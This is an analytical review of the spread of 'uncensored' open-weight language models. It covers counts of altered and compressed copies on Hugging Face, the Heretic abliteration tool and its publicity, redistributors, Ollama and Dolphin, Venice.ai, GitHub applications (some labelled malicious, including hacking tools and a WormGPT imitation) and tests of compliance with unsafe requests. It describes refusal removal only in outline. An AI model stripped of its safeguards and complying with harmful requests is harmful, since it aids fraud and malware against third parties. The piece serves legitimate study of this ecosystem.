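10a Labs uses the most useful categories but gives the least evidence that it applied them correctly. GPT-5 classified each candidate once, no person checked a sample of its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure precision or recall. Errors could change the headline count of originals without changing the headline total. For example, if GPT-5 had mislabelled 300 compressed copies as originals, the correct number of originals would be about 3,200, but the total would still be 12,360.

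Lin and colleagues ran 84 of the models that UFinder had labelled uncensored and judged that all 84 deserved the label. This is better evidence than 10a Labs offers, but the 84 were not a random sample of the 11,598. Lin and colleagues picked 12 models made by each of four methods, then added the models from which those 48 were derived. Compressed copies and abliterated models were therefore equally represented in the initial selection, although compressed copies make up three quarters of the full list and abliterated models about a twentieth.

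A count also goes out of date when accounts disappear. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, one large redistributor's account vanished from Hugging Face, along with 936 compressed copies. The same search run a few months later would have found fewer repositories from the same period.

### Weidmann's totals for Heretic

Newspapers also quoted Weidmann's own totals for Heretic as measures of the same thing as these counts. In May 2026 he claimed more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times. HeadTopics later gave his figure for downloads as more than 100 million.

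The first number, 3,500 by late May, is believable if it includes compressed copies but doubtful otherwise. 10a Labs attributed a little over half of new originals to Heretic, both in November 2025 and in early 2026. With about 338 new originals a month overall, that makes roughly 800 made with Heretic by early March. Reaching 3,500 originals by late May would have required about 1,000 a month from then on, more than five times the earlier rate. But originals in the 10a Labs data average 2.4 compressed copies each. Counting those copies, 800 originals become about 2,700 repositories by March, and 3,500 by late May looks easy to reach.

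The figure of 13 million downloads is also plausible. It works out at about 3,700 for each of the 3,500 models. The repositories for which Sokhansanj could obtain figures averaged about 5,500, although many had been online longer.

The later claim of a hundred million downloads is harder to assess. That is more than twice the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj tracked for uncensored models of every kind up to September 2025. Downloads could have risen that far if producers had altered several very popular new releases, and automated downloads could also have raised the total. None of the four counts can confirm or rule out the claim, because Sokhansanj stopped collecting data before Heretic existed, as did Lin and colleagues, and 10a Labs and NPR counted models but did not total their downloads.

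An outsider could have partly tested Weidmann's claims by searching for models labelled as made with Heretic and adding up their public counters. The total would have missed any models that had been taken down or whose uploaders hadn't credited Heretic, and it would not have shown the number of users.

### Most downloads go to a few accounts

Sokhansanj found that 1,303 accounts hosted the repositories in his study, but the top five received 60.6% of all tracked downloads. The top ten received 76.8% and the top 20 received 85.8%. Those 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories. The other 1,283 shared about 6 million downloads, or fewer than 5,000 each on average.

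The paper's abstract gives the first of these figures incorrectly, attributing "over 60%" of downloads to the top 5% of providers. The body of the paper correctly says the top five. The top 5% of the 1,303 providers would be about 65 accounts, and their share must be at least 85.8%, because 20 accounts alone had that much. 10a Labs repeats the error in its summary of an earlier version of the paper and also replaces downloads with models, saying that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of models.

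The largest account had 1,593 repositories and 9.2 million downloads, 21.5% of the total. Sokhansanj suggests that people gravitate towards providers with established reputations and that making reliable uncensored models takes expertise. The point about reputation fits the data better, because the largest account mainly redistributes models. Its share of downloads is evidence of where users go for copies, but very weak evidence of who has the skill to remove safety behaviour.

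The popularity of one account that mostly publishes compressed copies also casts doubt on another of Sokhansanj's findings. He reports that compressed models make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that most users prefer full-quality versions. That account alone has more than twice that share of downloads. He excluded about a third of the repositories from this part of the analysis because their compression labels were unclear, and treated others with no label as uncompressed, so he probably counted many compressed copies as uncompressed.

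Download figures were unavailable for 837 repositories, nearly a tenth of the total. Sokhansanj nonetheless argues that his figures for concentration are lower bounds, partly because hosted services rarely offer uncensored models. He found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to models from many companies. That supports his view that most people must download these models to use them, but it does not show that concentration is higher elsewhere. If different accounts dominate other hosts, overall concentration would be lower than on Hugging Face.

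### From Llama towards Qwen

Producers once worked mainly on American and European models, but they now use Chinese ones about as often. In the first three months of 2024, models derived from Chinese releases made up 1% of the new repositories that 10a Labs identified. Their share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Over the whole period, 38% of the repositories were derived from Chinese models and 57% from Western ones.

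Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the identified Chinese-derived repositories. Of the Western-derived ones, Meta's Llama accounts for 52%, Google's Gemma for 17% and Mistral's models for 15%.

Sokhansanj found the same shift using a different search. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before 1 March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Gemma's share also rose, from 4.2% to 11.9%, so the change was not simply a move from Western to Chinese models. Llama still accounted for about half of the repositories in his full dataset, partly because the data go back to 2023, when there were fewer alternatives.

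The quarterly shares from 10a Labs are less reliable than the overall trend because they include copies, merges and datasets as well as originals. If a large redistributor republishes a backlog of Qwen models, the Chinese share rises even though nobody has altered a new one. A model's country of origin can also be ambiguous. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published a version of Llama retrained to imitate its own R1 model, which a researcher could reasonably classify as either Chinese or American.

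10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, saying that people who alter models often start with Qwen because it is widely used. The base models chosen by prolific producers partly support this. One producer drew 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others drew 83% and 69% from Western ones, so there was no general preference for Chinese models. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen handles many languages well and has thorough documentation for people who want to retrain it.

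His explanation for the fall in the share of Microsoft's Phi, from 3.5% to 1.4%, has less support. He suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but he tested no Phi models, and producers may simply have been less interested in them. The origin figures are based on the companies that released the base models, and the counts do not record where the people who alter models live. An uncensored Qwen model may therefore be the work of someone in Europe or America.

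## How copies travel from first upload to application

10a Labs traced uncensored models through four stages. A producer uploads an original, redistributors make compressed copies, a catalogue such as Ollama's makes the model easy to install, and programmers build applications on it. Most people at one stage take no part in the next, and 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with the producers whose models they copy.

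### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had uploaded an original and at least 1,011 that had uploaded compressed copies. Only 24% of the producers, about 250 accounts, did both. One of them is Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models and has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, including some compressed copies.

Most producers (61%) published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals, or about 49 each. One of the busiest accounts used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

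Compression is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the next two were far smaller.

| Redistributor | Copies | Share of all copies | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-described team | 2,905 | 36% | Semi-automated, with about 3,000 public discussions of requests |
| An account that later vanished from the site | 936 | 11% | Picked models described in terms linked to uncensoring |
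| A student developer | 364 | 4% | Converts models of every kind, over 26,000 so far |
| A community of about 4,000 members | 218 | 3% | Converts models for Apple's chips |
| A three-person service | 127 | 2% | Automated conversion |

Even this table overstates how many independent groups are involved. The student claims to belong to the team in the first row, and the student and the team together made 40% of the copies. The thousand or so accounts below the top five averaged fewer than four copies each.

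A redistributor doesn't need the producer's help, because the original is public. The largest redistributor takes requests, so a user whose home computer can't run an uncensored model can ask for a smaller version. 10a Labs concludes that some redistributors respond to what users want rather than to producers' latest releases.

It is less clear how many of them care whether a model is uncensored. Whoever ran the account that vanished evidently did, but the student seems to convert almost anything. 10a Labs also gives a "selectivity" score, which it defines as the percentage of an account's models that are uncensored. The team scores 80% and the student 6%. But only 364 of the student's 26,000 models are uncensored, which is 1.4%. Because the student's score doesn't fit the definition, the team's 80% is weak evidence that it specialises in uncensored models.

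Copying can also remove restrictions on downloading a model. Some developers make people log in and accept conditions before downloading, as Meta does with Llama. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that third parties who host models don't necessarily ask for the same credentials.

The altered behaviour survives compression. Lin and colleagues tested 12 compressed copies, which answered 68% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

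### What an average of 2.4 copies hides

There are 8,164 compressed copies of the 3,471 originals, an average of about 2.4 each. The average doesn't show how evenly the copies are spread across the uncensored models. Ten originals would also average 2.4 copies if one had 24 and the other nine had none.

The real distribution is skewed in this way, though less extremely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9. Many of the one-off producers' originals may never have been copied, but 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies.

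The average may also be slightly too high. The data begin in January 2024, so they would include a compressed copy made that year from a 2023 model, but not the original model.

10a Labs infers from the average that a model's availability "no longer depends on its original producer". This is very likely true of the prolific producer's models. But a model that nobody copied still depends on its producer, and the average does not indicate how common such models are.

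Uncensored models also spread without any redistributor choosing them, because many smaller hosts copy models from Hugging Face to enlarge their catalogues and attract users. Lin and colleagues searched five smaller hosts for the 11,598 models on their list and found 3,826, or 33%. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope had 1,670, and the other three had 162 between them.

The 33% calls for some caution because the list includes ordinary releases that never had safeguards, which a host would have every reason to copy. Still, the ModelScope figure seems at odds with Sokhansanj's remark playing down the importance of other hosts, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models in China.

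### What programmers build

10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models and for terms describing likely applications. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. A project can therefore be listed for recommending an uncensored model in its instructions, even if many of its users choose another.

General-purpose chatbots make up 37% of the projects. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each, and the rest include role-play, storytelling and coding tools. At least 110 projects connect a model to the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to it without installing anything.

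Few of these projects have attracted much attention. Together they have just over 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. The 92 projects for sexually explicit role-play or storytelling average 3.7 stars, which suggests that most are personal experiments or serve very small groups.

10a Labs labelled 411 of the applications in the survey, or 25%, "explicitly malicious". The label covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, and those producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. In one clear case, a GitHub user maintains a pair of hacking tools built on a Dolphin model, one of them named as a malware generator. The user did not alter the model further, but added malicious instructions and tools around it. Other programmers use models from the same family for ordinary chat.

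The clause about content is much vaguer and could cover both erotic fiction written for consenting adults and material that is illegal almost everywhere. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 applications, or 75%, as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless programs, so if someone built a tool to summarise their own letters and chose an uncensored model because the usual one kept refusing, the tool could at best be classed as ambiguous.

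An AI model did the sorting, and again no human checked its accuracy. The best available comparison is a smaller survey by Lin and colleagues, in which two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be malicious. Most of the others were harmless programs for people to run on their own machines.

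The two reviewers counted a case only when they agreed, and they measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Their score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high score shows that they were applying the same standard, though they could still both be mistaken.

They judged the applications strictly. All 14 they called malicious were for explicit role-play or storytelling. One of these imitated Hitler's speeches, and its maker built it on Pythia, a research model that had no refusal training to remove. None of the GitHub applications they called malicious was a hacking tool.

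Differences in search methods probably explain part of the gap between 6% and 25%. Lin and colleagues searched only for model names, while 10a Labs also used 37 application terms and 21 topic tags. If any of those terms concerned hacking, they would have turned up more hacking tools. The later survey also covers several more months.

Classification errors could explain the rest, or even all of it. Suppose that 6% of the 1,643 applications, about 100, were really malicious. If the AI model caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in five of the others, it would have reported about 409, almost exactly the published 411. There is no evidence that it made that many mistakes, but no one has ruled it out. The 25% is therefore a rough first estimate of what programmers intended, and it does not measure how often anyone used the programs to do harm.

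GitHub also gives a partial picture of demand, because many businesses don't publish their code. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code; some offered more than one service. Role-play was far more common among these applications than on GitHub, but the search made this likely because two of the seven directories it used listed only sexually explicit chatbots.

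One subscription role-play service had over 14,000 active users, according to the statistics on its Discord server. It offered two Dolphin models under its own names, and Lin and colleagues identified them only by reading users' discussions. People can therefore use an uncensored model without knowing that it is uncensored or who made it. On nearly three quarters of the 52 sites, users could also choose a closed or censored model.

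### Dolphin, Ollama and convenience

Of the GitHub applications, 499 (30%) use Dolphin models, while only 109 use models from the producer whose originals led to about 1,800 copies. If programmers chose whatever was most plentiful on Hugging Face, that producer's models would probably be used in more applications than Dolphin's.

10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, which includes Dolphin in its catalogue by default. When a programmer names a model from that catalogue, Ollama can download and run it. Someone who goes directly to Hugging Face may have to choose among several repositories and compression levels, then find a program that can run the file. Ollama spares both the programmer and everyone who installs the application those steps.

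The projects' introductory README files fit this explanation. Ollama appears in 43% of them, while 14% refer to downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. These figures are among the more reliable in the survey because finding a name in a file takes much less judgement than deciding whether a program is malicious.

These figures only count mentions. Ollama also runs ordinary models, and a project may list it as one option among several. At least 43% of the files mention neither route, and some of those projects connect to a paid service instead. Hugging Face may matter more than the 14% suggests, because 10a Labs describes models passing from Hugging Face to Ollama and then into applications. Programmers who never visit Hugging Face may therefore depend on an upload there.

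Dolphin probably leads for reasons besides convenience. Hartford was well known among enthusiasts before most of today's producers had uploaded anything, and programmers often start from each other's code, which favours the models used in the first examples. 10a Labs also cites timing, since new applications began to multiply before Heretic came out. It did not compare similar models inside and outside Ollama's catalogue, which would have been a stronger test.

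Counting projects also gives small ones the same weight as popular ones. More applications use Dolphin than the prolific producer's models, but the Dolphin applications do not receive more attention. The 109 applications that use the prolific producer's models have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total for all 1,643 applications. 10a Labs suggests that the developers of several of the more visible projects, particularly Chinese-language chat programs, prefer these models.

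### Venice.ai

Venice.ai sells access to AI models and advertises privacy and a lack of restrictions. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, earlier founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift. *Welcome to Venice AI!* (Çıtak, 2024) described a new startup that used Meta's Llama 3 for its chatbot and Stable Diffusion for images. At that stage, Venice used models that other companies had already released.

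According to 10a Labs, Venice later paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, using both retraining and direct editing. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless reported that this was the default text model on Venice's service by August 2025.

Programmers could also reach the model through the online marketplace OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) announced that it was free and refused only 2.2% of requests, against 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from advertising, and a refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. This may well have been the one uncensored model that Sokhansanj found on OpenRouter that October.

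Because the weights were public, redistributors could repackage Venice's model. They made 73 copies, about 30 times the average for an original model, and two of the three largest redistributors took part. Anyone can run one of these copies at home without paying Venice. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either Venice's paid connection or the Dolphin model it commissioned. These projects include coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on criminal forums.

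Venice also sells access to a Chinese model altered with Heretic, a hobbyist method, in a catalogue of 144 models that includes mainstream closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Venice's own uncensored text model costs 20 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends. A programmer who already uses Venice for a mainstream model can switch to an uncensored one without dealing with another company.

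### Comparison with open models in general

Many of these patterns are common among open models in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review, uses Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user per model per day. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads. One of them, the community that converts models for Apple's chips, is also the fourth-largest redistributor of uncensored models.

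Ordinary models are often compressed too. In the family tree that Laufer and colleagues drew for an IBM model, 13 of the 18 direct descendants were compressed copies. That is one company's release, not an average, but it shows that an uncensored model is not unusual in having several compressed copies.

Users of both kinds of model also favour small ones. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights received about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of uncensored repositories have 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

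Carelessness about licences is widespread. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 web applications used an uncensored model commercially in breach of its licence. Laufer and colleagues, who studied models of all kinds, found that people who adapt a model often give the result a more permissive licence than the original had, sometimes in conflict with the original's terms.

Uncensored models differ from ordinary ones most in how people can access them. Hosted services run many ordinary models but rarely offer uncensored ones, so most people who want an uncensored model have to run it themselves. A compressed copy may be the only version that works for them, which makes redistributors more necessary to them than to users of ordinary models, who use redistributors mainly for convenience.

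Downloads of uncensored models are also more concentrated. The top 20 accounts in Sokhansanj's data received nearly 86% of downloads. Among the recent models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the top ten developers received about 53% and the tenth only 2.2%, so the top 20 received at most about 75%. Some of the difference may arise simply because the second set of figures covers image and speech models as well as text, and a larger, more varied market would tend to be less concentrated.

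Uncensored models also differ from other adaptations in their starting models. By February 2026, 70% of new adaptations of leading open models were based on Chinese releases, according to Lambert and Brand. The Chinese share of uncensored repositories had levelled off at about half. Producers and redistributors of uncensored models therefore seem to have kept working with Llama, Gemma and Mistral while others were moving to Qwen.

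The comparison is not exact, because Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged for home computers, which would inflate the figures for small, popular models. 10a Labs includes these copies, and they make up about two thirds of its repositories. New copies of old Llama models could therefore lower the Chinese share in its data even if most producers had already switched to Qwen.

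## Whether announcements caused the growth

Producers uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month to Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs, which calculated both averages, attributes the increase to Heretic. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the program and its publicity arrived together, and developers were also releasing new models to alter. People may have started removing safety behaviour because they read about Heretic or because it made the job easy, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which.

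### October and November 2025

Heretic's code was public for several weeks before it attracted much attention. The repository was created on 21 September 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. On 30 September it had one star and no forks, which are copies of a project's code that other GitHub users make, often to change it. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November, the month of the launch and the Hacker News discussion.

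Those 132 models were 55.5% of the month's originals, which implies a total of about 238. The other 106 showed no sign of Heretic. Since 106 is more than the earlier monthly average of 89, Heretic seems to have added to existing output more than it replaced it.

The later months look similar. Heretic's share was 54% in early 2026, so of the 338 originals released per month after the launch, about 183 were made with Heretic and 155 were not. Monthly output had risen by 249. Heretic's models account for about three quarters of that increase, and the rest is harder to attribute to the program.

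If people uploaded nearly all of November's 132 models after the Hacker News discussion on 17 November, they uploaded more than nine a day, compared with six or seven a day from December to early March. Publicity typically causes a burst that then settles down, but producers may also have started by working through the popular models already on the site.

The best evidence that the announcement mattered is that apparently nobody published anything made with the code in October, when it was already available. This assumes the code worked in October. Weidmann was still changing it on 30 September, and the first version that an outsider could comfortably use may have appeared only at the launch. In that case, the lack of a usable program would be enough to explain why nothing was published in October.

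### A rising trend and missing labels

Uploads could have grown a great deal during the months that averaged 89. If producers had uploaded 30 originals in January 2024 and the monthly number had risen steadily to 148 by October 2025, the average would still be 89. On that trend, about 154 originals would have appeared in November without Heretic, and about 163 a month over the whole period after the launch. The actual figure of 338 would then be about double the expected number, rather than nearly four times the earlier average.

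Under the same hypothetical trend, other methods would have produced 106 models in November instead of the expected 154, so about 48 of Heretic's 132 models would have replaced ones that people would have made another way. Most of Heretic's models would still have added to the total. 10a Labs reports averages for originals rather than monthly figures, so the real trend could be flatter or steeper.

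Some growth in uncensored models was likely because the use of open models in general was growing quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads only in late July 2025, but had reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. As more people run open models, more people encounter refusals. Each major release also gives producers a new model to alter, so a winter with many releases would have raised the number of uncensored models even if Weidmann had never written Heretic.

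Missing labels could also change the split between Heretic and other methods. Besides the 21% of originals with no recorded technique, 10a Labs identified another 17% as abliterated but could not name the tool. If that 17% applied to November, it would be about 40 models. If Heretic had produced all of them, its total would rise to 172 and the rest would fall to 66, below the earlier average. The month's total would still be 238, but Heretic would have replaced older methods to a greater extent.

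Two weaknesses in the data probably exaggerate the jump. The data omits models that uploaders deleted before 10a Labs collected it, and a model from early 2024 had much more time to be deleted than one from January 2026. Many uploaders also include "Heretic" in their models' names, which makes them easier to find with a keyword search than older models with ordinary names. Neither seems large enough to explain a nearly fourfold rise, but together they make the exact multiple unreliable.

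### Producers who came back

10a Labs also says that Heretic increased the number of producers from about 640 to at least 1,055. A running total can only go up, so the rate is more informative. About 29 new producers appeared each month before Heretic's launch, and about 92 each month after it. The later figure includes newcomers who used other methods, so not all of them can be attributed to Heretic.

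People who tried Heretic often used it again, which is the best evidence that it is easy to use. They published an average of 4.6 models each. Those who used TransformerLens, a research library for examining the inside of a model, averaged 3.5, and those who retrained models on data without refusals averaged 2.1. Among Heretic's users, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used retraining methods. Heretic's users also had less than five months to make a second model, while some of the others had more than two years.

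Publicity can persuade people to try a program once, but it is a poor explanation for why they alter a second or third model. According to 10a Labs, Heretic had reduced the work to a single command, which would make it easy to repeat. Heretic may also have attracted people who were already keener. One account that altered models from 72 families raises the average by itself, though it would hardly affect the share of people who stopped after one model.

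### Heretic's stars

Star counts give a longer history of interest in Heretic, although none are available from the launch itself. After the single star of 30 September, the next counts are from February 2026. *Heretic elimina i limiti di sicurezza dell'AI, perché è pericoloso*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reported 8,300 stars and 836 forks. A list indexed by ecosyste.ms showed 9,476 stars on 24 February. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, recorded 21,748 on 27 May, including 1,819 added in the previous 30 days. DonanımHaber's figure of more than 43,000 dates from around the end of November.

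| Period | Stars gained | Average per day | Publicity during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 to 24 February 2026 | About 9,475 | 96 | Launch and Hacker News |
| 24 February to 27 April 2026 | About 10,450 | 169 | GitHub Trending |
| 27 April to 27 May 2026 | 1,819 | 61 | *Financial Times* report, in the last two days |
| 27 May to the end of November 2026 | Over 21,000 | About 115 | Later press coverage, version 2.0 and the farewell notice |

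Heretic gained stars fastest in March and April, when it was on GitHub's list of trending projects. This was months after the Hacker News discussion. The rate had fallen by more than half before the *Financial Times* wrote about Heretic, and averaged nearly twice that lower rate over the following six months. These increases look like effects of publicity, but a project gets onto the trending list by gaining stars quickly, so in March the stars may have caused the publicity as much as the reverse.

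Most of this rise in stars also falls outside the 10a Labs data, which end in early March, so these figures don't show whether the number of new models also rose sharply that spring.

### Applications grew earlier

New GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs dates the acceleration to mid-2025, before Weidmann had created Heretic's repository, so Heretic cannot have started it.

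10a Labs thinks the growth happened because Ollama had made such models easy to install. This is plausible, but it too relies on two things happening at about the same time. Programmers were also building more with AI of every kind. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) cites GitHub's report that the total number of generative AI projects on the site rose by 98% in 2024. If uncensored applications had grown at the same rate, they would have doubled in a year. They grew about five- or sixfold in roughly a year and a half, so general growth probably explains a good part of the increase but not all of it.

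Production and use of uncensored models can easily have different causes. A producer needs a way to remove refusals and a new model to remove them from. A programmer building a chatbot needs only one uncensored model that works and is simple to install, and many programmers can use the same one. The Dolphin models were popular well before Heretic existed, and another 250 originals a month make little difference to a programmer who is already happy with Dolphin.

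The supply of altered models and the number of applications using them may still be linked over a longer period. Programmers who want the abilities of the latest Qwen or Gemma model need somebody to have altered it, and new originals keep the supply up to date. The published data on applications end in late 2025, only weeks after Heretic's launch, which is too soon to show whether its models led to more applications. The growing number of applications could also have encouraged producers to make more models.

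### What publicity does for other software

Hacker News can bring a project stars. Kraishan (2025), in *Launch-Day Diffusion*, followed 138 AI tools posted there in 2024 and 2025. The tools gained an average of 121 stars within a day and 289 within a week. The medians were much lower, because a few very successful launches pulled up the averages. Heretic averaged about 670 stars a week for its first 14 weeks, so it grew far faster than a typical launch and kept doing so long after it had left the front page. Something else must have sustained its growth, whether further publicity, recommendations from users or new models to try it on.

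Kraishan acknowledges that his design cannot establish causation. His prediction model supposedly uses only information available before launch, but its strongest predictor is the Hacker News score, which comes from votes cast afterwards.

Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues compared 163 AI projects in the month before and the month after somebody posted them on Hacker News, and found statistically significant increases in stars, forks and contributors. They conclude that the increases did not happen by chance, which is probably right, but the study had no control group of similar projects that nobody posted, so it doesn't establish what caused them. Developers have good reason to post when they have just released a better version, and the improvement could attract users by itself. The comparison also excluded projects less than six months old, to avoid confusing the effect of a post with a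 new project's early growth, so it would have excluded Heretic, which was eight weeks old at its launch.

Studies that begin with successful projects overstate the effect of publicity. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) surveyed the developers of 22 fast-growing projects about sudden rises in their stars. Of the 14 who replied, 11 pointed to social media, mostly Hacker News. One described more than a day on the Hacker News front page, followed by about a week on a GitHub page of top projects, which resembles Heretic's path. But a survey like this leaves out developers whose posts got no attention. *How do Developers Promote Open Source Projects?* (2019) found that only 10% of Hacker News posts about popular projects had some success.

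Fang, Lamba and colleagues (2022), in *This Is Damn Slick!*, studied 44,544 tweets about 2,370 GitHub projects using a better design than a plain before-and-after comparison. In one of their examples, a language-processing program began gaining stars faster before the first tweet about it, possibly because its makers had presented it at an event. A plain before-and-after comparison would have made Twitter appear responsible for growth that was already under way.

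They grouped tweets about the same project into bursts and compared each project with up to five others that had been growing in a similar way but that nobody was tweeting about at the time. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the tweeted project) − (change in the comparison projects)

If a tweeted project goes from 10 new stars to 14 while similar projects go from 10 to 13, the estimated effect of the tweets is one star, not four. This assumes that the projects would have kept growing alike without the tweets. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for new releases and appearances on GitHub's trending page, both of which make it harder to tell what caused Heretic's growth.

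A burst of tweets raised the number of new stars over the following three days by about 7%. This was just over one extra star, as projects had gained 16.5 on average in the period before a burst. The number of new people contributing code rose by about 2%, or roughly one extra contributor for every 250 projects. Bursts that came mostly from a project's own contributors brought in 38% fewer stars than those from other people. If the same holds for Heretic, recommendations from strangers may have brought it more stars than Weidmann's own posts.

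An effect of 7% is far too small to explain the growth of uncensored models in November 2025. But Heretic's launch was much bigger than an average burst of tweets from 2018 or 2019, and the study measured stars and contributors, not use. The study is more useful for showing how much an estimate can shrink once there is a proper comparison group.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) bought stars for a random selection of new Python packages on GitHub and found no discernible effect on downloads, forks or other activity. In a second experiment, they inflated packages' download counts and again detected no effect on later downloads. Random selection makes this the strongest evidence of the group. It seems to conflict with Borges and Tulio Valente's finding that three out of four developers check stars before using a project, but developers may check stars without basing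 their decision on them.

For Heretic, the experiments suggest that a high star count did not by itself bring in many users. They do not rule out that publicity did, because bought stars raise the count without bringing an audience, while thousands of programmers learn from a front-page Hacker News discussion that a tool exists and what it is for. The new packages were also obscure, so Shen and Sood's result may not apply to a project with tens of thousands of stars.

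### How to separate publicity from ease of use

Daily counts of new originals, with the technique and account for each, would be the most useful data. Researchers could compare them with Heretic's release history to see whether the first models followed the first working version or the first announcement. If a usable version had been available for some weeks without any uploads, publicity would be the better explanation. Daily download counts for the program itself would also help, since some people use Heretic without uploading the result.

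The effects of publicity and of improvements to the program are easier to separate after the launch, because the two did not always coincide. The *Financial Times* report of 25 May 2026 told a large audience about Heretic without making it any easier to use, so a jump in first-time producers over the next few weeks would be good evidence that publicity caused growth. Weidmann quietly announced the version that extended Heretic to models that can interpret images, mostly to people who already knew the program. If uploads then rose only for such models, that would suggest the new capability caused the increase.

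Labonne's tutorial of June 2024 would be another good test, because it brought publicity but no easy tool. If the number of new producers barely changed that summer, publicity alone was evidently not enough. Comparing the tutorial with Heretic would still have to allow for the growth of open models in between, perhaps by counting how many altered versions of each new model appeared in its first month.

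Researchers could also ask producers how they heard of Heretic and whether they had tried to remove safety behaviour before. Finding many who had tried and given up would support ease of use as an explanation for the growth, while finding many who first thought of it when they saw a headline would support publicity. An experiment like Shen and Sood's would give a firmer answer, but it would require researchers to promote a tool for removing safety behaviour.

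## Tests of what the shared models do

Most models shared as "uncensored" answer requests that ordinary models refuse. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave the same unsafe requests to 20 altered models from Hugging Face and five unaltered models. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. He counted a reply as compliance if it attempted the task, even vaguely. The figures therefore measure how often the models attempted an answer, which is easier to test than whether the answers were useful.

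### Fifty requests and 25 models

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them down to 50. They cover harmful instructions, bias and stereotyping, misinformation, breaches of regulations, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. He avoided the standard sets of test questions because people may have used them to train models not to refuse. All but three of his requests are worded plainly, without tricks.

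The average covers categories with very different results. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, rose from about zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving bias. Unaltered models, even Chinese ones, often answered requests that touch on China's rules about social stability and deepfakes. The average therefore combines requests that almost any developer would want refused with some that regulators outside China do not consider unsafe.

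Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its compliance. A model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth among the altered models, and a compressed copy ranked second. But his selection script favoured the largest models in each family. The list in the preprint includes nothing smaller than 14 billion weights, while the most common size among the 8,608 repositories was about 8 billion. The result suggests that a mid-sized altered model can be as compliant as a very large one, but it is weak evidence about the smaller models that many people run at home.

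The comparison group is also small, with five unaltered models. One of them, DeepSeek's retrained version of a Qwen model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The test didn't include the originals of most of the altered models, so some of the gap between altered and unaltered models may come from differences between the originals. Those differences can hardly explain much of the gap, since none of the five unaltered models came close to 80%.

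### Why 10a Labs gives a lower figure

10a Labs quotes a compliance rate of 74.1% for the same study. That figure comes from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which gave 18.8% for the unaltered models. The journal version, published in October, gave 80.0% for the altered models and 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Both versions tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, but Sokhansanj used a different AI model to judge the replies in the journal version.

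The judge in the journal version sorted each reply into one of six categories, from refusal to full compliance. The compliance rate is then:

compliance rate = (partly compliant replies + fully compliant replies) / all replies

Nonsense and error messages count as non-compliance. For the preprint, Sokhansanj used a DeepSeek model as the judge and inspected some of its decisions. For the journal version, he marked 300 replies himself and compared the marks of five possible judges with his own.

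| Judge | Chose the same category as Sokhansanj | Agreed on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (used in the journal) | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (used in the preprint) | 71.7% | 89.0% |
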